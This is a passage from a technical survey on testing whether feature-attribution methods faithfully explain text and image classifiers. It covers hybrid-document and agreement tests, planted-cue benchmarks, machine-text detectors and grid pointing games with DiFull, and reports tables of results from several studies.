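The evidence for the top of the ranking is weak. The difference between LIME and IP was not significant (p = 0.07). IP also gave identical lists for the two versions in 120 of its 200 comparisons, compared with about 10 for each other method, and 73% of its votes were "difficult to say". A method that always returned the same list for both versions would score 0.5 and also beat LIME and attention. In the 54 IP comparisons where people chose a version, they preferred the better one 33 times and the worse one 21 times. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

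The evidence against attention is stronger. With attention weights, people preferred the worse version in 49.5% of comparisons and the better one in 19.5%, and attention scored significantly lower than the other two.

### Human and machine sentences in one document

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, applied the test to detectors that classify a text as written by a person or by a language model. They started with 305 answers of 50 to 150 words each, some written by people and the rest by ChatGPT. They shuffled the sentences and joined enough of them to match the average length of the originals. They used the 2018 scoring rule, with the class the detector predicted as the target.

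All three detectors use transformers, which the 2018 experiments did not. Biyang Guo and co-workers trained the first on ChatGPT answers from the same collection, and it labeled 99% of the ordinary documents correctly. Irene Solaiman and co-workers trained the second on output from the older model GPT-2, and it labeled 92% correctly. The third, DetectGPT, needs no training. It makes small changes to a text and uses a language model to measure how much the text's probability falls, because the drop is usually larger for machine-written text. To save time, Schoenegger and colleagues used a small language model and 5 altered versions of each text instead of 100, and DetectGPT's accuracy was 74%.

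They tested LIME and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. They also tested Anchor, which returns a rule instead of scores. The rule is a set of words from the text that should preserve the detector's verdict with a chosen probability, here 75%, when other words change. The words in a rule have no order of importance, so there is no highest-scoring word to check. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore award the share of the rule's words that come from the right documents. In the notation of the previous section, for a rule $A$ on hybrid $X$,

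$$\text{hit}^R(X) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \mathbb{I}\big[\,y(X, t) = f(X)\,\big]$$

An Anchor rule with four words, three of them from documents with the predicted origin, scores 0.75. A rule made of random words has the same expected score as a single random word, so the chance level doesn't change. But any word in Anchor's rule can lower its score, while SHAP and LIME are scored only on their top word.

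| Method | Guo | Solaiman | DetectGPT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Anchor | 0.681 | 0.492 | 0.596 | 0.589 |
| LIME | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.631 | 0.546 |
| Random token | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.577 | 0.565 |

SHAP scores highest on every detector, but its mean score after correction for chance is only about 0.29, compared with 0.81 for LIMSSE on the Yelp GRU. On DetectGPT, its lead over LIME is not significant. DetectGPT alters the text at random, so its output varies between runs and any explanation of it is noisy. Schoenegger and colleagues report that Anchor's lead over random tokens is significant, but their binomial test assumes that each hybrid scores 0 or 1, and Anchor's scores are fractions.

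LIME did no better than chance overall. It was limited to only 1,000 samples for the first two detectors and 500 for DetectGPT, to match SHAP's running time, and its explanations of the same document barely agreed from one run to the next. That would explain a score near chance, but not its score on the Solaiman detector, which was significantly below chance.

The paper's token removal test gave a different ranking. Schoenegger and colleagues masked up to ten of the highest-scoring tokens in ordinary documents. Where the detector's original prediction was correct, accuracy fell by 50.4 percentage points for SHAP, 46.9 for LIME and 28.3 for Anchor. Masking random tokens reduced it by 51.2 points, so none of the methods beat random masking. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), Schoenegger writes that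 SHAP beat the random baseline in both faithfulness tests, but the thesis's results table also gives 50.4 for SHAP and 51.2 for random masking. Masking ten tokens in such a short text probably disrupts a detector's prediction wherever the masks fall. Anchor's figure is low partly because the method looks for words that are enough to keep a prediction unchanged, and other words may also be enough.

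In the user study, 36 participants looked at a detector's verdicts on 18 documents and predicted its verdicts on 18 similar ones. Each participant then saw one method's explanations for the first set and predicted again. Accuracy fell from 0.741 to 0.644 with LIME (p = 0.006), and rose from 0.755 to 0.778 with SHAP and from 0.694 to 0.699 with Anchor. The methods rank in the same order as in the hybrid test, though only LIME's change was statistically significant. Participants nevertheless rated LIME the most useful of the three.

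### Whether one sentence can count as machine-written

Every sentence in these hybrid texts has a true origin, and *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024) tests whether classifiers can identify it for each sentence. The test works only if the origin leaves a trace in the sentence that the detector can use. Sentiment classification has a milder version of this problem. *Author's Sentiment Prediction* (2020) reports that classifiers do worse on documents whose paragraphs disagree with the overall label.

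In machine-written text, some sentences may carry no trace at all. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, found some sentences that occur in both human and machine texts, and they give "Thank you for your letter" as a typical case. They also calculate how many sentences the best possible detector needs. If sentences are independent of one another, the number grows at least in proportion to

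$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\,\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of a machine text that reads like human writing, and $\delta$ measures how far apart human and machine sentences are, from 0 to 1. The target accuracy $\epsilon$ is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. The bound is four times as high when half of the machine text reads like human writing as when none of it does. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses similar mathematics to conclude, more hopefully, that detection is nearly always possible with enough text. Under both results, a passage can be easy to classify even if each of its sentences is nearly uninformative.

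Experiments on short texts have had mixed results. In one, described in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector got worse when essays were cut from about 300 words to as few as 50, and performance was very limited at the shortest lengths. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) proposes a third verdict, "not enough text", for such cases.

However, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.87 on fragments of 25 characters, or four to five words. The detectors were trained separately for each length on a single collection. The result shows that fragments this short can contain signs of machine generation, but a detector trained on whole documents may not rely on them.

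If every machine-written sentence carries a little evidence, the hybrid test still makes sense, although the single highest-scoring token is a noisy indicator of where that evidence is. The test is harder to justify if a detector relies on how sentences fit together, because shuffling destroys that. Schoenegger notes that some earlier detectors use measures of coherence, and frames the detection task in a way that rules out mixed texts. A hybrid therefore has no correct label and is an input the detectors were never meant to handle.

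The chance levels suggest that this matters for at least one detector. On Yelp, a random word scored well above one half because the classifiers tended to predict the label of the majority of the text. For the Solaiman detector, a random token scored 0.484, so its verdicts on hybrids did not follow the majority, although it classified 92% of ordinary documents correctly. SHAP still beat chance by 15 points, so the sentences had some influence on the verdicts. But a miss on this detector could come from a bad attribution or from a verdict that no particular sentence explains.

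Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a localisation test that does not depend on true origins. They deleted words from the end of a document and had a language model write a new ending, cutting further back until the detector changed its verdict. Credit for the new verdict should fall mainly on the new ending. SHAP gave the new ending a higher average score than the unchanged beginning in 77% of cases, against 59% for LIME, 29% for Anchor and 50% for random scores. The choice of region is better justified here because replacing the ending changed the detector's verdict, though the loss of the old ending may also have contributed.

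With the Guo detector, 153 of the 162 changes were from "machine" to "human", even though a language model had written the new ending. Since this detector rarely mistakes a human answer for a machine's, nearly all of those documents contained no human writing. A test based on true origins would have had no correct place in them for the "human" credit.

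## Whether landing on the labelled text shows that an explanation is true to the model (2020–2022)

The detector that classified machine-written endings as "human" illustrates a general objection to the hybrid test. A faithful attribution credits whatever the classifier used to make its prediction, which may not be text with the matching label.

The hybrid test handles the surname "Kolstad" better than human marks do, but it can still score the name wrongly, because two of its 13 appearances are in posts from newsgroups other than electronics. Suppose a hybrid contains a sentence with "Kolstad" from one of those two posts, along with an ordinary electronics sentence, and the classifier predicts electronics because of the name. An attribution that gives "Kolstad" the highest score is right about the classifier but counts as a miss, while one that picks "voltage" from the electronics sentence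 counts as a hit, even though the classifier barely used that word. The test is safe from this error only when odd cues stay in documents with the label they signal, and developers most want to catch classifiers that rely on such cues.

### Labels and the model's reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels. Labels express what the model ought to do, so a test built on them measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches people's expectations. They also want explanations of wrong predictions to be as testable as explanations of right ones. In a footnote, they list the hybrid document paper among works that confuse faithfulness with plausibility.

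This criticism is a little harsh on Poerner and colleagues. They wrote that a good explanation should reflect what the model attends to, not what people attend to, and the label they explain is the one the model predicted, whether or not it is correct. But the regions where credit should land still come from star ratings and newsgroup names, so the criticism applies to that half of the test.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, measured how much a model's reasons can differ from a person's. They trained BERT, a widely used transformer, on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, and it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, leaving only the passage and the answer options, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, and its confidence mostly fell by less than 0.1. With four options,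 unrelated answers would match about 25% of the time. People asked to mark the important words would surely mark some in the question, but a faithful attribution would often give the question little credit.

Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with human judgement can be some evidence of faithfulness. Most attribution methods compute their scores without access to human marks, so any agreement between the two probably comes from the model. Disagreement is uninformative, because the model may have used something else. By the same reasoning, a hit in a hybrid document is modest evidence of faithfulness, but a single miss is hardly evidence against it.

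### The subject–verb agreement test

In another test in the 2018 paper, grammar determines the region. An English present-tense verb agrees with its subject, as in "the keys on the table are". Poerner and colleagues cut Wikipedia sentences off just before the verb and trained four networks to predict whether it would be singular or plural. When the prediction was correct, an attribution counted as a hit if its highest-scoring word was the subject.

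LRP picked the subject in 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the network, and LIMSSE in 62% to 67%. Always choosing the word before the verb would have scored 66% or 67%. Which text should get the credit is more certain here than in a hybrid document, but there are exceptions. In "few if any events in history are", the subject is "events", but "few" already strongly suggests a plural.

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, used the same test to study a model instead of a method. The model was an LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. Hao gave it sentences built from fixed templates, checked whether it preferred the correct verb form, and used LRP to explain the difference between the logits of the two forms. Hao counted a hit when the subject's LRP score had the largest magnitude, positive or negative.

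| Template | Example | Model accuracy | Hits on subject | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The senators laugh | 100% | 65% | 50% |
| Clause after "said" | The mechanic said the manager laughs | 96% | 55% | 20% |
| Prepositional phrase | The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% | 20% |
| Object relative clause | The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% | 17% |
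| Same, without "that" | The officers the parents hate laugh | 57% | 20% | 20% |
| Two verbs | The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% | 25% |

The last column gives the chance rate, which is one divided by the number of positions before the final verb, counting "in front of" as one position. The 65% on simple sentences is only 15 points above chance, and the 16% on object relative clauses is no better than chance.

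These low scores have different causes. On object relative clauses, the model itself did badly, given that guessing between two verb forms would score 50%. Hao concludes that the model could not identify the subject in these sentences and was probably relying on the other noun. If so, LRP's top score was correctly placed on a word other than the subject.

On sentences with two verbs, the model was almost always correct, and LRP gave much of the credit to the first verb and the word "and". Verbs joined by "and" usually share a subject, so "smile" is a good clue that "swim" should be plural too. The model and LRP may both be working properly here, and the mistake is assuming that credit belongs on the subject.

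Results on simple sentences suggest, though not conclusively, that LRP is at fault. In these sentences a noun such as "Senators" is the only word that shows number, and the model never made an error, yet LRP gave its top score to "The" 35% of the time. Hao found that the scores of a noun and its "the" often partly cancelled, so the article may actually change the noun's influence inside the network.

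A hit rate alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. Hao therefore compared it with the model's accuracy across ten templates and found a correlation of 0.65. Hao takes this as evidence that the model succeeds by finding the subject, which is reasonable but is based on few data points and assumes that LRP is reliable. Poerner and colleagues instead assumed that the networks used the subject, and graded the attribution methods on that basis.

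Building a model by hand removes the doubt about how it reasons. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, did this by setting the weights of small LSTMs. One task was to decide whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. In "aacb", the answer is yes because of the two a's and the b, so the c should get no credit. Hao tested occlusion, plain gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and LRP, and all five gave wrong attributions for some of the networks. Some credited the c, and others missed an a. The gates in the hand-built networks are almost fully open, which may make these networks harder for the methods than trained ones, but the errors certainly come from the methods.

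*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) also identifies a mathematical limit to what a well-placed score can show. It covers methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear, meaning the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. A positive score from such a method does not in general imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero score does not imply that the output ignores the feature.

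### Whether rankings survive wrong regions

The argument of Poerner and colleagues that comparisons between methods survive imperfect regions works if the errors have nothing to do with the method. Suppose the model's strongest evidence lies outside the labelled region in a share $e$ of the hybrids. A method finds that evidence with probability $a$, and when it fails, it lands in the labelled region with probability $c$, the chance level. Its expected score is

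$$(1-e)\,a + (1-a)\,c = c + a\,(1 - e - c)$$

The score rises with $a$ as long as $e$ is less than $1 - c$. If the chance level is 0.5 and a tenth of the regions are wrong, a method that finds the evidence 95% of the time scores 0.88 and one that finds it 80% of the time scores 0.82. The better method still ranks first, though the gap between them is 6 points instead of 15.

The argument fails if a method tends to choose words that people consider typical of a class. A method could do this without ever running the classifier, by counting words in the training data and giving the top score to the word in the hybrid that is most typical of the target label. For "positive", it would pick a word like "lovely" or "excellent". Ten sentences nearly always include such a word in the right place, so this method would score close to 1, higher than the 0.90 that a perfectly faithful method would score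 in the example above.

No method in the 2018 comparison is that extreme, but LIMSSE leans that way. Its short snippets capture a word's usual effect but miss its effect in a particular text. On the agreement test, Poerner and colleagues saw it highlight any singular noun, regardless of its role in the sentence. This tendency may explain part of LIMSSE's narrow lead over LRP on hybrid documents, but it can't easily explain the wide gap between LIMSSE and the gradient norm, because LIMSSE does run the classifier on every snippet.

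Good results in user studies, such as the one Sydorova and colleagues ran, do not establish that an explanation is true to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would do better with the system, even though its explanations had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

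Later comparisons of plausibility and faithfulness give no general answer. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) compared attribution methods with asking a language model to name the important words. The attribution methods were more faithful and, in most cases, also agreed better with the words people marked, so the two rankings were mostly the same. But *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) found that words named by the model were more faithful than those chosen by LRP or input times gradient, at least for the first few words.

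*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) reports a sharper conflict, using artificial time series with known informative regions. Attributions for class 1 scored higher against those regions on seven of eight datasets, while attributions for class 0 scored higher on a perturbation test on six of eight. This compares classes rather than methods, so it doesn't directly refute the defence, but it shows that the two kinds of test can disagree even when the informative regions are known.

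Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever achieve perfect faithfulness, so they propose grading methods by how faithful they are on a given task or kind of input. A ranking from hybrid documents could contribute to such a grade for topic or sentiment classifiers, where large gaps between methods are hard to explain by wrong regions.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Another objection is that nobody writes reviews like the hybrids. A classifier trained on whole reviews has had no training on text that switches restaurants ten times, so its behaviour on the hybrids may be a poor guide to its behaviour on normal reviews.

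Poerner and colleagues answer that each sentence in a hybrid remains grammatical, even though the document makes no sense, whereas deletion tests feed the model broken sentences. The agreement test does not alter its text. The defence of hybrids is fair for classifiers that add up short clues, but weaker for one that gives extra weight to a reviewer's closing verdict, since shuffling can put that sentence anywhere.

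Unfamiliar inputs are also less of a problem in a hybrid test than in a deletion test, where they distort the measure itself. In a hybrid test, the method explains the model's prediction on the hybrid document. The model did compute that prediction, even if the text is strange, so a faithful method should be able to trace it. But the assumption about where the evidence lies may be wrong, and a method that works on hybrids may not work on ordinary documents.

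Neither main family of attribution methods is faithful by the strict definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Gradients don't predict the effect of removing a whole word, and perturbation methods rely on altered inputs that the model never trained on.

How a test alters the text can decide which method wins. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the prediction, Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE blanks out the rest of the sentence. In a test that deleted the top-scoring words, leave-one-out led with 0.541, ahead of Marg at 0.477 and HEDGE at 0.466. When the test replaced those words instead, Marg led leave-one-out by 0.391 to 0.378. When it blanked out the words ranked as unimportant, HEDGE came first. Each method won on the test that most resembled its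 own calculation, and Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods. Hybrid documents avoid this bias because they don't require removing any text.

### Planting a cue

The uncertainty about the region disappears if the experimenter decides what the model will rely on. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) partly did this, using images and models in which some features should matter more than others. But a feature can predict the label perfectly without the model using it, if something else in the image also predicts the label. Two studies from 2021 address this problem in different ways.

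Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words in real texts. Their concern was the kind of shortcut that sentiment classifiers learn from movie reviews, where a phrase such as "3 out of 10" can lead the model to ignore the rest of the review. They used three kinds of cue:

- **One token.** The token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
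- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They added texts with a cue to a normal training set, making it 20% larger, and trained a model on the mixture. They trained a second model of the same design on the original data only. Both then classified test texts that all contained the cue. Models trained on the mixture got at least 99.7% right and those trained on the original data got 50%, so only the cue could predict the labels of these texts. Adding the cue texts to the training set lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.6 points or less on average. The results were very similar on test texts where the cue contradicted the original label.

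The objection about unfamiliar inputs largely doesn't apply to this design, because the model was trained on texts containing cues. For the two-token cues, Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a special token alone would not mark a text as artificial.

They scored each method by the share of cue tokens among its top $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the size of the cue:

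$$p@k = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big|\,\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)\,\big|$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts. The table gives the results on SST2, a set of short movie review sentences.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
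| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Integrated gradients uses a placeholder token as its baseline in this table. With an all-zero baseline on BERT, it did no better than input times gradient. LIME used 3,000 altered texts.

The gradient norm, which did badly on hybrid documents, was the best method for BERT. Its lowest score on any of the nine BERT models was 0.87, on long movie reviews. On the LSTM, it typically found only one of two cue tokens. For the token-in-context cue in a set of Wikipedia comments, finding both meant reading 26 tokens down its ranking on average, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged.

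The tests also measure different things. The gradient norm has no sign, which hurts its results on hybrids but not in the planted-cue test, where every special token in the cue counts as correct and nothing else competes with the cue. The gradient norm may therefore be very good at finding the text BERT used but unable to show which label that text supports.

Success on a simple cue did not carry over to harder ones. On the long reviews, input times gradient found the LSTM's one-token cue every time but scored 0.35 for the token in context. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

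In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) limited how accurate a model could be without the planted cue. Before planting it, they kept each original two-way label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A model that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original content is useless, and a model with 95% accuracy must be using the cue almost exclusively, so nearly all of the credit, in absolute value, should fall on the cue.

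They first tried this on photographs of easily confused bird species, using artefacts such as watermarks and blurring as cues. None of the five methods consistently gave the cue nearly all the credit. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit in regions that covered 40% of the image. Correcting that figure for the size of the region, as the hybrid test's scores were corrected for chance, gives about 0.48.

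Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much credit the cue should receive when the original content remains useful. For a perfect classifier, they used Shapley values to divide the gain in accuracy over guessing between the cue and the content. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with the cue, and at most $r$ with the content alone. The cue's contribution, averaged over both orders of adding them, is at least $\frac{1}{2}[0.5 + (1-r)]$. The total gain is 0.5, so the cue's share is at least $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.8$, the cue should receive at least 70% of the credit. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other artefacts.

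A model can also use the absence of a cue as evidence. If only positive images have a watermark, a model can predict "negative" because the watermark is missing, and the correct region to credit is where it would have been. Attribution methods often found this region more easily when the watermark was present than when it was missing. The problem is worse in hybrid documents, because a classifier that predicts "negative" after finding too little praise has not relied on any particular word, so the test has no correct place for the credit.

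Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that the articles were the only clue to the label. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, yet it put just 8.6% of its attention on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as attributions for this kind of network. The text experiments did not test gradients, LRP or LIME, but they did test rationale models, which select some words and classify using only those. These models selected the articles almost perfectly in the simple version, but when half of the articles were uninformative, they often selected those as well.

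With a planted cue, researchers know which text should receive credit, but they are testing a different model from the one a developer wants to use. The classifier in the experiment learned from altered data, so a method that finds "#0" in it may still miss a subtle pattern in the developer's classifier. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a model on a known cue and check that the method finds it, and only then apply the method to the real model. Bastings and colleagues found large differences between cues and networks, which suggests that the trial should closely resemble the real case.

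### Cues in more recent work

*UNMASK* (2026) distinguishes correlations in the training data from those the classifier relies on. It treats an attribute $a$ of a text as potentially misleading if it changes the probability of a label in the training data, $P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$. The classifier may rely on only some of these attributes, so the method first searches the data for them and then tests causally which ones affect the model. A correlation such as the one between "Kolstad" and electronics would only be a candidate until the causal test showed that it affected the model.

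Missing cues have also remained a problem. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), an image classifier learned to rely on a planted patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, a common attribution method for images, could not show why because the patch was not in the test image. Finding the reason required tracing the error to the training images.

Recent papers on attribution methods for large language models still use deletion tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its method on six models using deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the embeddings of important tokens to zero and measures the change in the probability of the correct next token.

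## Image grids and the share of credit (2021–2022)

Researchers who plant a cue know where the credit belongs, but only for a model trained on that cue. Two studies of image classifiers did not need planted cues. The first measured the share of credit that fell in the right region. The second cut the connections between regions, so any credit outside the right region had to be wrong.

### A cell in place of a bounding box

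Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, joined nine pictures of nine different classes in a 3×3 grid and explained each class in turn. The score for a class is the share of its positive credit that falls on its own picture. This test became known as the grid pointing game. For class $c$,

$$s_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in I_c} a_c^+(p)}{\sum_{k}\sum_{p \in I_k} a_c^+(p)}$$

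where $I_k$ is the cell that holds the picture of class $k$, and $a_c^+(p)$ is the credit for class $c$ at pixel $p$, with negative credit set to zero. An attribution that puts all its positive credit on the right picture scores 1. One that spreads it evenly over an $n \times n$ grid scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.11 for a 3×3 grid and 0.25 for a 2×2 grid.

This chance level is simpler than the one for hybrid documents, which depended on the label the classifier predicted. In a grid, the cells are the same size and each class is the target in turn, so the classifier's bias toward some classes doesn't affect it. A class-agnostic attribution, which produces the same map for every class, also scores exactly $1/n^2$ on average, because the cells' shares of that map add up to 1.

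A grid cell is also a looser target than a bounding box. The "sink" map that highlighted a faucet counted as a miss in the 2016 pointing game, but it would score well in a grid because the faucet is part of the sink picture.

Böhle and colleagues built the grids from the pictures that the network classified most confidently, 500 from one collection of small images and 250 from another. They reason that an attribution can highlight a picture for its class only if the network can classify that picture when it is shown alone. If the evidence is weak in every cell, any method's score moves towards chance. The selection doesn't favour any method, because all are tested on the same pictures, but the results cover only easy cases.

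The study mainly introduced a new kind of network, the CoDA-Net, whose logits are exact sums of contributions from the pixels. These built-in contributions scored higher than every other attribution method applied to the same network. Böhle and colleagues also trained the network with different settings of a parameter that pushes its weights to align with patterns in the input, and more alignment gave higher localisation scores. The score therefore depends on the model as well as the method, so methods can be compared fairly only on the same model.

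### What the highest point misses

The table gives invented figures for three attributions of the class "cat" in a 2×2 grid. Each attribution has ten units of positive credit in total.

| Attribution | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | Highest pixel | Highest-point result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cat | Hit | 0.90 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Cat | Hit | 0.30 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Dog | Miss | 0.70 |

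The highest-point rule scores attribution B as a hit, the same as A, although B's credit is spread almost evenly. It scores attribution C as a miss because the single pixel with the most credit is on the dog, although most of C's credit is on the cat.

The same arithmetic applies to the restaurant review, "The food was cold. The staff were lovely." With the scores given earlier for "positive", the second sentence has 2.3 units of positive credit and the first has 0.1, so the share is 0.96. The earlier faulty scores, with "cold" at +2.0, also produce a hit, but the share is only 0.52.

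*Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method of that name, had already criticized the highest-point game for measuring only precision. It changed the game so that a method explains the network's top five predictions and can reject any prediction whose map has a highest value below a threshold. This version still doesn't score the rest of the map.

Several pixels can tie for the highest score, which is a problem for tests that use the highest point but not for those that use the share of credit. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines the rule in the software library Quantus, which counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the target region. LIME divides an image into patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. Picking one tied pixel at random removed most of the advantage that LIME and KernelSHAP, a similar method, had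 under the Quantus rule.

However, the share also has a weakness, because it discards negative credit before adding up the rest. Suppose each cell has 100 pixels, all scored +1 or −1. The cat cell has 60 positive and 40 negative pixels, and each of the other three cells has 50 of each. The net credit is 20 in the cat cell and zero elsewhere, so all of it is in the correct cell. But the share is 60 out of 210, or 0.29, barely above the chance level of 0.25. Averaging the scores within each cell before discarding the negative ones would raise the share to 1.

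*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) found that integrated gradients and input times gradient, computed for the pixels, put positive credit outside the right cell nearly as often as inside it. Blurring the maps, which averages neighbouring scores, greatly improved both methods on one network, VGG11. With the widest blur, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM. That blur's window was 257 pixels wide and each picture in the grid only 224, so the high score shows that the credit was on the right picture but not whether it was on the right part of it. On a second network, ResNet18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not input times gradient.

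A rule that counts only high scores is less affected by this noise. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) counted a success when most of the top 15,000 scores fell in the right cell of a 2×2 grid. Integrated gradients succeeded 66% of the time, and the paper's own variant, which selects features over several rounds, succeeded 83% of the time. The test used only 25 grids and a different network, so the results aren't directly comparable with Rao and colleagues' near-chance shares, but the scoring rule may explain part of the difference.

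### Credit that crosses between cells

The grid game assumes that evidence for a class comes only from the picture of that class. Rao and colleagues show a grid where this fails, with one dog in the top left cell and a dog of another breed in the bottom right. The network classifies each picture correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog also raises the logit for the first dog's class, because the two animals share simple visual features. Occlusion credits both dogs and loses points for it, although it correctly reflects what the network computed.

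Choosing confidently classified pictures doesn't rule this out. Suppose the second dog raises the logit of its own class by 12 and that of the first dog's class by 3. Between those two classes, the network would give the second dog's class a probability of 0.9999, above the 0.99 threshold that Rao and colleagues used. Suppose also that the first dog raises its own class's logit by 12, the other pictures contribute nothing, and the effects are additive. An exactly correct attribution for the first dog's class then puts 3 of its 15 units in the second dog's cell, so it scores 0.80, while a method that gives the second dog no credit scores 1.

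Rao and colleagues removed the doubt by changing the network. In a setting they call DiFull, they pass each picture through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns visual features into logits. No connection runs from one picture to another picture's head, so the logit for the first dog cannot depend on the second dog, and any credit given to the second dog is an error.

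Blanking out the other pictures would not give the same guarantee, because a blank patch can still affect the output through its shape and position. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) make this point in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, an extended version of the study.

DiFull is artificial, so Rao and colleagues also built a less artificial version, DiPart. The whole grid passes through the convolutional layers, but each head uses only the features located over its own picture. A convolutional feature depends on a limited area of the image, its receptive field, so some information from neighbouring pictures can leak in near the borders, but little from further away.

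In both settings, they also placed pictures of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, for example two butterflies. Only the first butterfly can affect the first head. A method that highlights anything resembling a butterfly credits both and loses points.

### How the ranking changed

Rao and colleagues tested eleven methods on VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 attributions per method in each setting. They computed each attribution for the pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. The table shows the results for five of the methods. "Mixed" means a method placed credit well on only about half of the grids.

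| Method | Ordinary grid, pixels | Ordinary grid, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | Near chance | Good | Near perfect |
| Integrated gradients | Near chance | Good | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Below chance | Good | Last layer worse than on the ordinary grid |
| Occlusion | Mixed | Good | Near perfect for pixels, slightly lower for later layers |
| RISE | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

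People normally apply Grad-CAM to the last layer and gradient methods to the pixels. Compared that way on the ordinary grid, Grad-CAM scores much higher, but its task is simpler because it explains only the final step of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and input times gradient to the last layer too, the advantage largely disappeared.

On DiFull, the order reverses even when each method is applied at its usual layer. Grad-CAM gives each visual feature one weight, averaged over all positions, and then credits the feature wherever it appears. If a feature responds to butterflies and the grid contains two, both get credit, although only one can influence the logit. The ordinary grid never contains two pictures of the same class, so it cannot reveal this fault.

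RISE covers the image with random masks and credits whatever remains visible when the logit is high, so pixels in a disconnected picture get credit just for being visible at the same time as pixels in the right one. The results on DiPart were very similar to those on DiFull, except that gradient methods lost some accuracy at earlier layers because of leakage at the borders.

DiFull can expose a bad attribution method, but a near-perfect score doesn't confirm that a method is good. The gradient with respect to a disconnected picture is zero, so gradient methods pass automatically. A method that assigned random scores within the right cell and zero elsewhere would also pass. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot measure whether credit is placed correctly within the right cell.

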